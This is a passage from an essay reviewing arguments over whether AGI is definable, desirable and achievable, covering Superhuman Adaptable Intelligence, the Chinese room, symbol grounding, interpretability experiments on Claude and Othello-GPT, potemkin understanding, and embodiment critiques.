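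Goldblum and colleagues argue that real problems are like the second version. There is almost never a shorter way to describe random labels than to list them. The chance of shortening a random string of bits by 20 bits or more is less than one in 500,000. Yet Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels of most of the real datasets they tried. They also rearranged tables of data on things like advertising clicks and flight delays as if they were pictures, and gave them to networks designed for images. The networks still predicted well, although the tables had no spatial structure. A preference for simple patterns seems useful well beyond the domain a system was built for.

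These datasets are not a fair sample of all possible problems, because people collect data where they expect to find patterns. LeCun could again call this our blind spot. But it doesn't matter much for AGI, because a machine would have to match people only on problems that people can solve.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves that a learner cannot get its preference for simple patterns from experience alone. In the paper's example, a rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in that range, and a learner has seen 4 go to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that 0 goes to 0. However, about 288 quintillion rules fit what the learner has seen, and they are split equally among the 19 possible answers for 0.

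Suppose evolution does the learning. Each creature in a very large population is born with one rule, and each day every creature whose rule is wrong about that day's number dies. If all the rules start out equally common, the creatures that survive three days do no better than chance on the fourth. Learning from many past problems doesn't help either, because predicting which problem comes next is itself a problem of the same kind.

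So every learner needs some bias that it didn't learn. Ebtekar and colleagues think the best candidate is a bias towards rules that short programs can compute. They also think nature may have started with something like it, since simple mechanisms arise more easily than complicated ones. An ideal learner with this bias would eventually do about as well as any learner a computer could run. Nobody can build the ideal learner, because its predictions are uncomputable. Even if someone could, a specialist with good background information could stay well ahead of it for a long time.

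This last point strengthens LeCun's case. He and his co-authors argue that a system which spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each, and that a system specialized in protein folding will do it better than one that also has to fold laundry. The first argument leaves out that learning can be shared between tasks with common structure, as they acknowledge for some tasks. The second may be right, but a general system could use specialized ones. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) describe a future AI model that achieves superhuman chess performance by downloading a chess program when asked to play.

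### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose three criteria for a useful definition of the field's goal. It must be feasible, at least in theory. It must be internally consistent, so a definition that claims to be general must really be general. And it must be assessable, with a clear way to measure progress.

Goldfeder and colleagues find that every well-known definition of AGI fails. Universal intelligence isn't feasible, because no finite system could do well in so many environments. The definition from Hendrycks and colleagues isn't consistent, because it treats the abilities of a well-educated adult as general. The definition in OpenAI's charter can't be assessed, because that would require testing a system on an ever-growing list of jobs. The most common complaint is inconsistency, and it is mostly about the word "general". Goldfeder and colleagues argue that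 the wording matters because it names the goal of a whole field.

In place of AGI, they propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and to perform useful tasks humans can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills.

On feasibility, one of the three criteria, SAI is in one way more demanding than AGI because it has to exceed people, not just match them. It looks feasible because the system only has to be able to learn each task, not do all of them from the start. But Ebtekar and colleagues' result also applies to learning how to learn. If every possible series of tasks were equally likely, experience with earlier tasks would not make a system any quicker at the next one. SAI avoids this problem by leaving out useless tasks, and a definition of AGI can do the same.

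SAI is more consistent than competing concepts because it isn't presented as general. Its scope is a little uncertain, since the paper's summary requires it to surpass people at anything "important", while the formal definition requires it to surpass them at any task. SAI is close to what Hassabis means by general intelligence, except that SAI must also learn quickly.

The main difficulty with SAI is assessing it. Goldfeder and colleagues admit that they leave others to define "utility", the property that makes a task outside the human range count. Suppose one system learns bookkeeping in a day and Welsh in a month, and another takes a month for bookkeeping and a day for Welsh. We can't say which adapts faster until someone decides how much each skill matters. *The Relativity of AGI* makes the same objection to AGI. The speed of learning also depends on what a system already knows. Chollet's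 definition corrects for earlier knowledge and practice, but SAI's metric, as Goldfeder and colleagues state it, doesn't. SAI seems to be good advice about what to work on, but to share the difficulties that its proponents find in AGI.

### Do shifting definitions show a failing research programme?

Longmire, the independent researcher who wrote *The AGI Mirage*, makes a more ambitious argument from the disagreement over definitions. (LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its policy against AI-assisted writing, which Longmire had disclosed, but this has no bearing on whether the argument works.)

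The argument relies on the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, who held that researchers protect the core ideas of a programme by adjusting the assumptions around them. This can be healthy. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Lakatos called such a programme progressive, because the adjustment led to a new prediction that came true. He called a programme degenerating if its adjustments only explained away failures.

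Longmire thinks this has happened to AGI. Before 2020, he writes, it meant human-level ability across cognitive domains, with the Turing test as the benchmark. When language models passed informal versions of the test without being able to reason or plan, Google DeepMind introduced its levels of AGI, which he considers a legitimate change. In 2024, as companies' AI projects kept failing, OpenAI redefined AGI in terms of economically valuable work. In 2026, a commentary in *Nature* declared that AGI was already here, using a definition that leaves out understanding, bodies and autonomy. In Longmire's view, the last two changes made AGI easier to reach and led to no new predictions.

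The history doesn't fit this pattern very well. OpenAI's definition is from 2018, as also noted in *AGI*, a guide to definitions by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and in 1997 Gubrud was already defining AGI by the work it could do. Some definitions have become stricter, as DeepMind's did between 2023 and 2026. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme, also seems to have raised his standard. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, but now thinks they can't learn from experience or make real breakthroughs.

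Longmire also treats companies, investors and academics as one programme whose position keeps changing. Many of them never agreed with each other, so someone who proposes a looser definition may not be trying to rescue another person's failed prediction.

His evidence about abilities is also out of date. He treats AI systems' poor performance on really new tasks as a confirmed prediction, citing scores of about 1% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of Chollet's grid puzzles. Newer models have done far better on it. To his credit, Longmire says what would change his mind, including a system of the current kind that passes tests of novelty designed to defeat it, revises its picture of the world from new observations, and gives more varied answers as tasks become more unfamiliar. He puts the chance of this within five years at about 10%. He also asks sceptics to say what would change their minds.

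Even if the definitions had shifted just as he describes, that wouldn't show that the concept is useless, because many useful concepts started out vague. Wilhelm Johannsen introduced the word "gene" in 1909 without knowing what a gene was made of. Geneticists were mapping genes along chromosomes by 1913, forty years before anyone worked out the structure of DNA. People measured temperature with thermometers for well over a century before physicists could explain what it was. Some concepts never get an agreed definition. Although it argues against AGI as a goal, *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* points out that people still dispute what privacy and fairness are, and it cites an argument that the dispute about privacy is useful because it lets the idea adapt to new circumstances.

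Early geneticists, however, could agree on what a breeding experiment showed, and two people with thermometers could agree on which room was warmer. People can also agree on which of two systems is closer to AGI. Both ways of scoring GPT-4 and GPT-5 in the previous section put GPT-5 far ahead, although they give different numbers. But people don't agree on whether a system *is* AGI, just as those who agree on which room is warmer may disagree about whether it is warm. So the lack of a definition is a serious problem for companies that announce AGI, but a much smaller one for researchers who want to make systems more general.

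### A poor goal or an unreachable one?

Whether AGI is a good goal is a separate question from whether it is possible, since many things that people can build are not worth building. The best-known critics of the goal mostly don't try to show that AGI is impossible.

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, by Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, argues that focusing on AGI makes it harder for researchers to choose good goals. It describes six traps. The shared word gives a false impression of agreement, and vague goals encourage experiments that could not prove a claim wrong. Researchers present choices about values as if they were technical, and adopt goals because of money or luck instead of merit. They rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. They also leave out communities and academic disciplines that should have a say. The paper recommends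 many specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people.

They admit that researchers might be able to keep the goal and define it better. Their main objection is that people like AGI because it promises a single vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many goals. If the field must have one overall goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. But people disagree about what benefits human beings at least as much as they disagree about AGI.

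I think the best reply is that aiming at generality has been productive. Goldblum and colleagues describe how engineers once built separate systems for separate tasks, and how one type of network, the transformer, now does many of them. Researchers pursuing only narrow goals might have discovered later that one type of network could do so much. This doesn't show that AGI should be everyone's goal, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could reasonably answer that researchers can study general methods without aiming for AGI.

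Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AGI isn't a milestone like the first atomic bomb, whose explosion was unmistakable and changed the world at once. They expect AGI to have no clear threshold and no sudden effect, because businesses take decades to build products around a new technology, retrain workers and reorganise. They also distinguish capability, which is a property of an AI system, from power, which depends on what people allow the system to do. For instance, an AI system might have the knowledge needed for medical research, but it can't replace a medical researcher if society doesn't let it experiment on people. They conclude that we could only tell in retrospect whether a system was AGI in the sense that people care about.

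Their claim that a declaration of AGI would have no implications for businesses was too strong when they made it, because OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft still had its AGI clause in May 2025. The clause was peculiar to that contract, so it doesn't affect the main argument.

The speed of adoption matters more. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan says that AI systems will often have to learn to handle unusual cases inside real organisations, which limits how fast things can change. Ajeya Cotra, who studies the future of AI, asks what happens if systems get better at transferring what they learn from areas where data is easy to collect. A system that needed little practice in each new workplace would spread faster than electricity or computers did. This is a good reply because AGI is supposed to have the skill that would remove the delay. But better learning wouldn't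 remove delays that come from laws or from people's reluctance to reorganise.

Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that AI might one day speed up AI research without limit, which could cause sudden changes. They want early warning of this, but say that definitions of AGI don't capture it, since either could arrive without the other. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in 2026 that people who expect AI to change everything at some point should name that point, such as when AI research becomes fully automated, and say why. This would keep the idea of a milestone but drop the word "AGI".

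Hanna and Bender object to the term "AGI" because, they argue, it lets technology executives collect billions in private investment and public money while avoiding accountability. Promises of future abundance, in their view, distract from present problems. They connect the term with Stargate, a huge AI infrastructure project that Donald Trump announced in January 2025, and with a proposal in the US House of Representatives to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. They advise readers to ask which social or political problems someone who talks about AGI wants to cover up.

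It's sensible to ask who gains from a claim, but the answer doesn't tell us whether the claim is true. Jasmine Sun recounts in *agi (disambiguation)* that Goertzel wanted the term "AGI" partly to bring together a budding community of researchers, so it didn't start as a sales pitch. Critics of AGI can have commercial interests too. LeCun's company, for example, is developing an alternative to the language models he criticises. Hanna and Bender give good reasons not to let a company's promise of AGI decide how governments spend money or regulate AI, and those reasons would hold even if the company could keep its promise.

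## Can computation and data produce understanding?

Many people who call AGI a mirage believe that computation over data cannot produce understanding. The best-known arguments for this belief are thought experiments about semantic understanding, which is a grasp of what symbols are about. Most experiments on language models instead test functional understanding, the ability to use information correctly.

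### The Chinese room

In the late 1970s, researchers at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning wont fix it* (Bishop, 2020) illustrates this with a nursery rhyme. Given the story of Jack and Jill and asked why Jack went up the hill, such a program could answer that he went to fetch a pail of water. The researchers claimed that their programs understood the stories. They had invited the philosopher John Searle to give a talk, and he found this claim so astonishing that, before he arrived, he devised a thought experiment against it, which he published in 1980.

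Searle imagines that he is locked in a room with three piles of paper covered in Chinese writing. He can't read Chinese, or even tell it from Japanese or meaningless squiggles. A rulebook in English tells him how to match symbols across the piles by their shapes, and which symbols to hand out in return. The people outside call the piles "the script" (general background knowledge), "the story" and "the questions". They call the rulebook "the program" and the symbols he hands out "the answers". They also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. In time the rules become so good that his Chinese answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He understands the English stories, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese.

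The room supports an argument with three premises:

1. Programs are formal, which means that they handle symbols only by their shape.
2. Minds have content, which means that thoughts are about things.
3. Handling symbols by their shape (syntax) is not enough to give them meaning (semantics).
4. Therefore, programs are not minds.

The thought experiment is meant to establish premise 3. Searle runs the program without understanding Chinese, so running the program can't be enough for understanding Chinese. As Bishop points out, Searle explicitly aimed the argument at any computer simulation of the mind, so it applies to a neural network as much as to Yale's software. Searle accepted that some machines can understand, since he regarded the brain as a biological machine. He denied only that running a program is enough.

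The best-known objection is the systems reply, which holds that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the piles of paper, and that the whole system may understand Chinese even if he doesn't. No single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese either. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders can reply that his head would then contain two sets of abilities, one for English and one for Chinese, and that the English-speaking Searle has no access to what the Chinese-speaking one understands.

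Bishop supports Searle with the example of a joke. If someone passes a Chinese joke into the room, Searle may return a suitable response, but he won't get the joke or feel like laughing, as he would if he heard it in English. The example vividly describes what Searle lacks, but defenders of the systems reply already accept that he doesn't get the joke. The disagreement is about whether anything else does, which Searle can't settle by reporting his own experience.

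Searle's Chinese room argument depends on the intuition that a man with a rulebook and some paper can't add up to something that understands. The room is easy to picture only because we imagine it much too small. A language model with 100 billion parameters performs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions for each token it produces. At one per second, Searle would need more than 6,000 years to write a single token. We have no reliable intuitions about a system like that, so the thought experiment leaves open whether it would understand Chinese.

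### Words defined by other words

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad turned Searle's complaint into an engineering problem, which he called the symbol grounding problem. Suppose someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. They look up the word for "horse" and find only more Chinese words, each defined in the same way, so they never learn what any of the words refer to. People do decipher dead languages, but Harnad thought they can do this because they already speak a language and know the world it describes.

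His solution was to connect a basic stock of symbols to the senses. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and is told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, will recognise the first zebra they see. The word "zebra" is connected to the world through the words that define it. Ishita (2026), in *The Ontic-Epistemic Distinction*, thinks that language models may be an enormous version of the Chinese dictionary, in which case more text gives them more definitions but doesn't connect those definitions to the world.

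The main reply is conceptual-role semantics, the view that much of a word's meaning is its role among other words. This works well for a word like "seven". Nobody can point to the number seven, and someone who knows that it comes after six, is prime, and makes twelve when added to five seems to know what it is. The view also helps with a word like "horse". Text records that horses eat grass, are bigger than dogs, sleep standing up and once pulled ploughs. Each fact rules out other things that "horse" might stand for, and a large body of text contains thousands of such facts.

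The words "left" and "right" show the limits of this reply. Text records that the heart is slightly to the left and that most people write with their right hand. If we swapped the two words in everything ever written, along with related words such as "clockwise" and "anticlockwise", the pattern of connections between words would stay the same. A learner with only text could therefore work out that the heart is on the opposite side from the hand most people write with, but not which side that is.

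So a word's role can settle much of its meaning, but not all of it. The learner could find out which side is the left from a single labelled picture, and many current models learn from pictures. People also disagree about whether pictures are enough or a mind needs a body that acts.

### The octopus on the telegraph line

Bender and another computational linguist, Alexander Koller, applied this worry to language models in 2020. They distinguished form, such as marks on a page or sounds in the air, from meaning, which they defined as the relation between form and what a speaker intends to communicate. They argued that a system that receives only form has nothing to learn meaning from, because what a speaker intends to communicate is usually about something outside language.

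In a thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is excellent at finding patterns and learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks, the octopus gets by with the kind of general praise B gave A's earlier inventions. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus doesn't know what bears and sticks are, so it can't suggest anything useful.

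Bender and Koller sent a similar plea for help to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and got useless replies. Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller could answer that people have written a lot about bears, and that a model trained on all of it can repeat what they wrote. That is a fair answer, but it implies that the octopus failed because it had too little text about bears, so the story doesn't show that text could never supply what it needed.

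Bender and Koller's argument is also limited to training on text alone, so it doesn't apply to all computation over data. They accepted that a system might learn meaning from text combined with something else, such as pictures, or from computer code combined with tests that show what the code should do.

### Does computation as such understand nothing?

Bishop makes a much broader claim, that computation can't understand anything at all. He is replying to Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who thinks AI goes wrong because it learns associations instead of causes. Pearl describes a ladder that rises from seeing (people who buy toothpaste tend to buy floss) to doing (what will happen to my headache if I take an aspirin?) to imagining (was it the aspirin that cured it?), and he places current machine learning on the lowest rung. Bishop thinks climbing the ladder wouldn't help, because the machine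 would still only be computing.

One of his reasons is the Chinese room. Another is his own argument, which he calls "Dancing with Pixies". It starts with a simple machine that Alan Turing described. The machine cycles through three states, Q1, Q2 and Q3, moving one step at each tick of a clock. A car's milometer counts 000000, 000001, 000002 and so on. If we decide that 0 stands for Q1, 1 for Q2, 2 for Q3, 3 for Q1 again, and so on, the milometer goes through the same series of states as the machine.

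Turing's machine can also have an input, a brake that keeps it in its current state. The number of possible series of states then grows enormously with time. But only one series actually happens during a particular period, and if we know when the brake was on, we can match the milometer to that one too. Any physical system that keeps changing, even a rock warming in the sun, could take the milometer's place. So if going through the right series of states were enough to produce consciousness, Bishop argues, the rock would be conscious, and everything around us would be full of tiny minds, which he calls dancing pixies. He finds this absurd and concludes that computation can't produce consciousness.

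Functionalists answer that running a program takes more than going through one series of states. The system must also be one that would have done something else if the input had been different. The philosopher David Chalmers developed this answer in the 1990s. With the brake off, Turing's machine would have moved on, but the milometer would have counted the same way. Bishop has responded that steps a machine never takes can't affect what it experiences.

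He may be right about experience. But functional understanding depends on the steps a system would have taken if given a different input. A child who has memorised only that seven eights are fifty-six answers that question correctly but doesn't understand multiplication, because the child would have failed if the teacher had asked about six eights.

Bishop switches between the two senses of understanding. His paper opens by describing genuine understanding as applying knowledge seamlessly from one domain to another, which is the functional sense. Several of his examples are also functional failures. Apple's assistant Siri mishandled a request to put a litre of books on a shopping list. Internet users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages within a day of its release in 2016. An image classifier identified a specially patterned toy turtle as a rifle from every angle. Better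 programs can correct failures like these, but that would neither strengthen nor weaken the pixies argument, which is about feeling.

### A table of every possible reply

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that talks sensibly without being intelligent. Its programmers have written down a sensible reply to every possible message, and the machine looks up the message and prints the reply. The only intelligence involved is the programmers'. Since the machine could behave exactly like an intelligent person, Block concluded that intelligence depends on how behaviour is produced as well as on the behaviour itself.

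The table would be very large. Suppose that messages are 20 words long and that there are 10,000 words to choose from:

number of messages = 10,000²⁰ = (10⁴)²⁰ = 10⁸⁰

That is about as many entries as there are atoms in the observable universe, and they cover only the first message. The right reply to a second message depends on what came before, so a table for two messages would need 10¹⁶⁰ entries. Bishop reports that Pearl dismisses the table because of its size. Pearl was asking how a real machine could pass a test. Block's argument is about what intelligence is, and it still holds because it only requires the machine to be possible in principle.

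If a real machine replies well, that is good evidence that it isn't simply looking up its replies, because the table it would need is so large. A system might have stored a trillion (10¹²) messages with their replies. Most of the 10⁸⁰ possible strings of 20 words are gibberish, but even if only ten words made sense at each point, there would be 10²⁰ sensible messages, and the system would have stored one in every 100 million. If it replied well to sensible messages chosen at random, it would have to be working out most of its replies.

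People often ask the same things, though, so stored replies can handle much more of ordinary conversation than they could if messages were random. Microsoft's chatbot XiaoIce took some of its replies from a database and generated others with a neural network. Bishop reports that it had over 660 million users, whose conversations lasted 23 turns on average. A long and pleasant chat is therefore weak evidence of intelligence. Success on unusual questions is better evidence because the system can't simply look up the answers, but it doesn't show how the system produces them. The system might be using shortcuts that will fail on the next unusual question, and researchers have to examine its internal workings to find out.

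### Looking inside the models

An early and influential attempt used the board game Othello, in which players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and turn over their opponent's discs. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "E3". The model never received the rules or a picture of the board. After training, more than 99.9% of the moves it predicted were legal. Li and colleagues then trained separate programs, called probes, to work out from the model's internal activity whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probes were wrong about fewer than 2% of squares.

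A probe can find information that a model doesn't use, so Li and colleagues also edited the model's internal activity to represent one disc as the other colour. The model then mostly predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. It had learned to track the board because this helped it predict text. But Othello is a tiny world with exact rules, and the list of moves completely determines the board. It was unclear whether a model trained on ordinary language would have anything similar.

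In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reported evidence from Anthropic's Claude models. A language model processes text in layers, each of which updates long lists of numbers called activations. Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a small change in the activations at a given layer affects the activations at the last layer, from which the model reads off its next word. They averaged this over 1,000 texts:

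J = average of (change in last layer / change in this layer)

J translates a model's activations partway through a computation into a list of words that the model is disposed to say, whether or not it goes on to say them. For example, when Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the list showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successive layers, although the model wrote only 49.

They then replaced one of these hidden words with another and observed what happened to the answer. These are some of their results with Claude Sonnet 4.5:

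| Task | Hidden word replaced | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of legs on the animal that spins webs | "spider" by "ant" | 8 | 6 |
| Opposite of "small", asked in Chinese | "big" by "long" | the Chinese for "big" | the Chinese for "long" |
| Famous author in the language of a Spanish passage | "Spanish" by "French" | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continuing the same passage | "Spanish" by "French" | Spanish text | Spanish text |

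The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, so the model must have worked it out on the way. In 50 questions with an unstated middle step like this, replacing that step produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Replacing the middle step took effect earlier in the network than replacing the answer itself. This suggests that the model uses the middle step to compute the answer, and that the effect doesn't just come from a trace of "6" in the activations for "ant".

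When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China", the same replacement led the model to give China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. The method was less reliable across a wider set of 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, working best for countries and worst for numbers. The new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the change.

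Removing the ten most active hidden words at each point, across many layers, reduced the model's accuracy on questions that require an intermediate step to almost zero. The model could still judge whether a text was positive or negative, and it did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions. Its accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

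These results are hard to explain if a model only associates questions with answers. They fit the view that meaning comes from a word's role, because the model's representation of France is connected to many facts about France and can be used to derive whichever one is needed. The method is still crude. It finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and many replacements failed, perhaps because of limitations in either the method or the model.

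Anthropic published this research on its own models and invited outside experts to comment. *A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026) explains the research to general readers by comparing the hidden words to the small part of brain activity that a person has conscious access to. The experts' responses appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), where Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind includes an independent replication of some of the findings on a model that anyone can download. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, whose theory of consciousness inspired the research, call it a landmark but warn against comparing Claude too closely with people, partly because it has no body and no lasting memory of events.

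Searle could accept all of these results and still deny that they show semantic understanding, because he would regard a representation that leads to other representations as more symbol handling. The results are evidence about functional understanding, and whether they are also evidence of semantic understanding depends on whether functionalism is true.

### Right definition, wrong use

There is also evidence that models lack functional understanding of concepts they can explain. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) describes how GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't rhyme. The paper calls such failures "potemkins", after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

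Their explanation begins with why exams work for people. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. Since people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways, a few well-chosen questions are enough to detect them. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions a keystone, and define it as follows:

- An interpretation f marks each possible example or definition of a concept as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation.
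- S is a keystone if every interpretation a person might have that agrees with f* on all of S is f* itself.
- A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation agrees with f* on all of S but differs from f* somewhere else.

If models can misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, then passing a human exam doesn't show that a model understands the subject.

To measure how often this happens, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined them correctly 94.2% of the time and were then tested on the concepts they had defined correctly. When they had to say whether something was an example of a concept, about 28% of their answers were wrong. The paper reports this as a "potemkin rate" of 0.55, on a scale where 1 means no better than guessing. When they had to produce an example that met certain conditions,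 or edit one, 40% of their answers were wrong on each task, which the paper reports as 0.40 without rescaling. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at producing examples, with 23% wrong, and Qwen2-VL did worst, with 62% wrong.

A forum post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the same tasks to people. The lack of a human comparison is the study's main weakness, because a person who knows what a haiku is can still miscount syllables, and we can't tell how many of the models' mistakes were similar slips. The post also halves all the error rates to undo the paper's rescaling, but the paper rescales only the rate for recognising examples. The post grants that people would probably make fewer mistakes than the models, even going by its lower figures.

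Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether models are consistent. In one test, a model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later had to classify it. The rate of disagreement, again on a scale where 1 means guessing, ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini, a model trained to reason step by step, to 0.64 for GPT-4o. In another test, models wrote new questions about a subject, answered them and graded the answers. One model correctly wrote that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked its own answer wrong. The average rate was 0.62, which means the grade was wrong or inconsistent about 31% of the time. Here o3-mini did no better than average, at 0.66, so step-by-step training didn't remove the problem.

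These results are compatible with those of Gurnee and colleagues, because a model can represent a concept and use it in some tasks but not in others. Its explanations may also come from a different process than its actions. Dehaene and colleagues mention research from 2025 in which a model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it had really added them. In people, a good explanation is strong evidence of skill because the two usually go together, but they go together less reliably in the models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested.

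Those models came out in 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about today's models. The test questions are public, so researchers could give the same test to current models and to people to see whether the gap has closed.

### From missing understanding to missing ability

Suppose Searle and Bishop are right that no program grasps what its symbols are about. This limits what programs can do only if people do something that requires such a grasp. The Chinese room can't show that there is any such task. Searle stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so he assumes that a program could match people at answering questions in Chinese and argues that it still wouldn't understand Chinese.

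Ishita tries to fill this gap. She argues that a lack of grounding makes systems fail when a situation differs from their training data. Her main example is the "reversal curse". A model that has learned that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer may be unable to say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. Newer models can often answer correctly, but Ishita suspects that their training data contains such facts in both directions, and says that models still fail with invented facts.

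Whether a model can reverse a fact depends on how it receives the fact. Lukas Berglund and colleagues, who discovered the reversal curse, found that models had trouble reversing facts learned during training but could reverse facts given in the prompt. That looks more like a problem with retrieving memories than a failure to grasp what "mother" means. People have similar trouble reciting the alphabet backwards, although they know the order of the letters.

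Ishita's other example is Chollet's grid puzzles. Progress on them has continued, though she says it has stalled. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, verified a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5 on the original puzzles. A critic can always point to the harder versions. But if failure on new puzzles was evidence that models lack understanding, success must be evidence either that they have it or that the puzzles don't require it. Either way, the example no longer supports her argument.

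She also proposes that a model's mistakes would have to have consequences for the model itself. A bacterium that mistakes poison for food may die, whereas a language model that invents a fact only has its parameters adjusted. But her definition counts consequences for goals as well as survival, and a program that learns by trial and error does worse at its goal when it makes mistakes. She would have to explain why that isn't enough, and which task requires more.

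The octopus argument at least includes a specific task, helping with an emergency that nobody has described before. Left and right are a clearer example, because a system trained only on text could answer every written question about directions and still turn the wrong way when someone tells it to turn left. So some things people do require some connection between words and the world.

But the connection this task requires is an ordinary causal one, which a camera and a motor could provide. Searle considered a robot with a camera and said it would only receive more symbols, so it still wouldn't understand anything. If he was right, a robot could turn left on request without understanding "left" in his sense, so the task doesn't require semantic understanding.

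A machine without feelings would fail at any task that involves feeling by definition, such as being amused by a joke. But definitions of AGI are about what a system can do, such as explaining why a joke is funny or writing one that makes people laugh. Bishop's argument gives no reason to think a machine would need to be amused to do either.

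## Why might general intelligence need a body?

Searle didn't think that a robot body would help a computer to understand anything. Other critics think a body would make all the difference, but they disagree about what kind of body and what it is for. There are four claims to keep apart:

- Intelligence needs a human body, or at least a human way of life. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus came closest to this view when he argued that computers can't be intelligent because they have no body, no childhood and no culture. Fjelland (2020), in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized*, revives his argument.
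- Intelligence needs some body, though not necessarily a human one. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, think it has to be a living body, so they would accept a crow but not a robot. Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student in computer science, would accept a robot. In The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025), he argues that AI should learn by acting in an environment.
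- Intelligence needs sensory contact with the world while it is learning. This is LeCun's view, and a system without a body could meet the requirement by watching videos.
- Only physical tasks need a body. Hendrycks and colleagues don't argue for this, but it fits their decision to leave motor skills out of their definition of AGI.

Washing dishes takes something like hands, but people disagree about whether a system also needs a body, or senses, to be good at conversation, law or medicine.

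### Knowledge that nobody can put into words

In 1964 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute working on AI, hired Dreyfus as a consultant. He wrote a report called "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence". The leaders of the AI project thought it was nonsense and didn't want RAND to publish it, but according to Fjelland it became the most requested report in RAND's history. Dreyfus expanded it into a book, *What Computers Can't Do*, in 1972.

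He argued that much of what people know is tacit, as Denning still does. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi's example was riding a bicycle. Cyclists keep their balance by steering towards the side on which they are falling, so they travel in a series of small curves. For a given angle of lean, the curves follow a rule:

sharpness of the curve ∝ 1 / speed²

A cyclist who goes twice as fast needs to turn only a quarter as sharply. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and learning it wouldn't make them ride better.

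Dreyfus and his brother Stuart thought all expertise is like this. Beginners follow explicit rules, but experts don't, and experts who try to explain what they do usually fall back on the rules for beginners. If programmers can only give a computer what somebody can state, a program built from experts' explanations will perform like a beginner. This was a good objection to the expert systems of the 1980s, which consisted of rules programmers had collected from specialists.

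The need for tacit knowledge is a poor objection to neural networks, because they learn from examples without anyone having to state the rules. The program AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned from 150,000 games between competent players and then improved by playing against itself. Strong Go players can often say only that a position has "good shape", yet AlphaGo learned to judge positions better than they do. Fjelland concedes that AlphaGo handles tacit knowledge, so he needs another reason to think Dreyfus was right.

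### "Computers are not in the world"

Fjelland argues that computers will never have intelligence like ours because they don't grow up, belong to a culture or act in the world. He contrasts the idealised world of Go, where rules and numbers capture everything that matters, with the world people live in, which includes tools, customs and other people. Following the philosopher Martin Heidegger, he says that we have the concept of a chair or a hammer only because we grew up in a culture where people use them.

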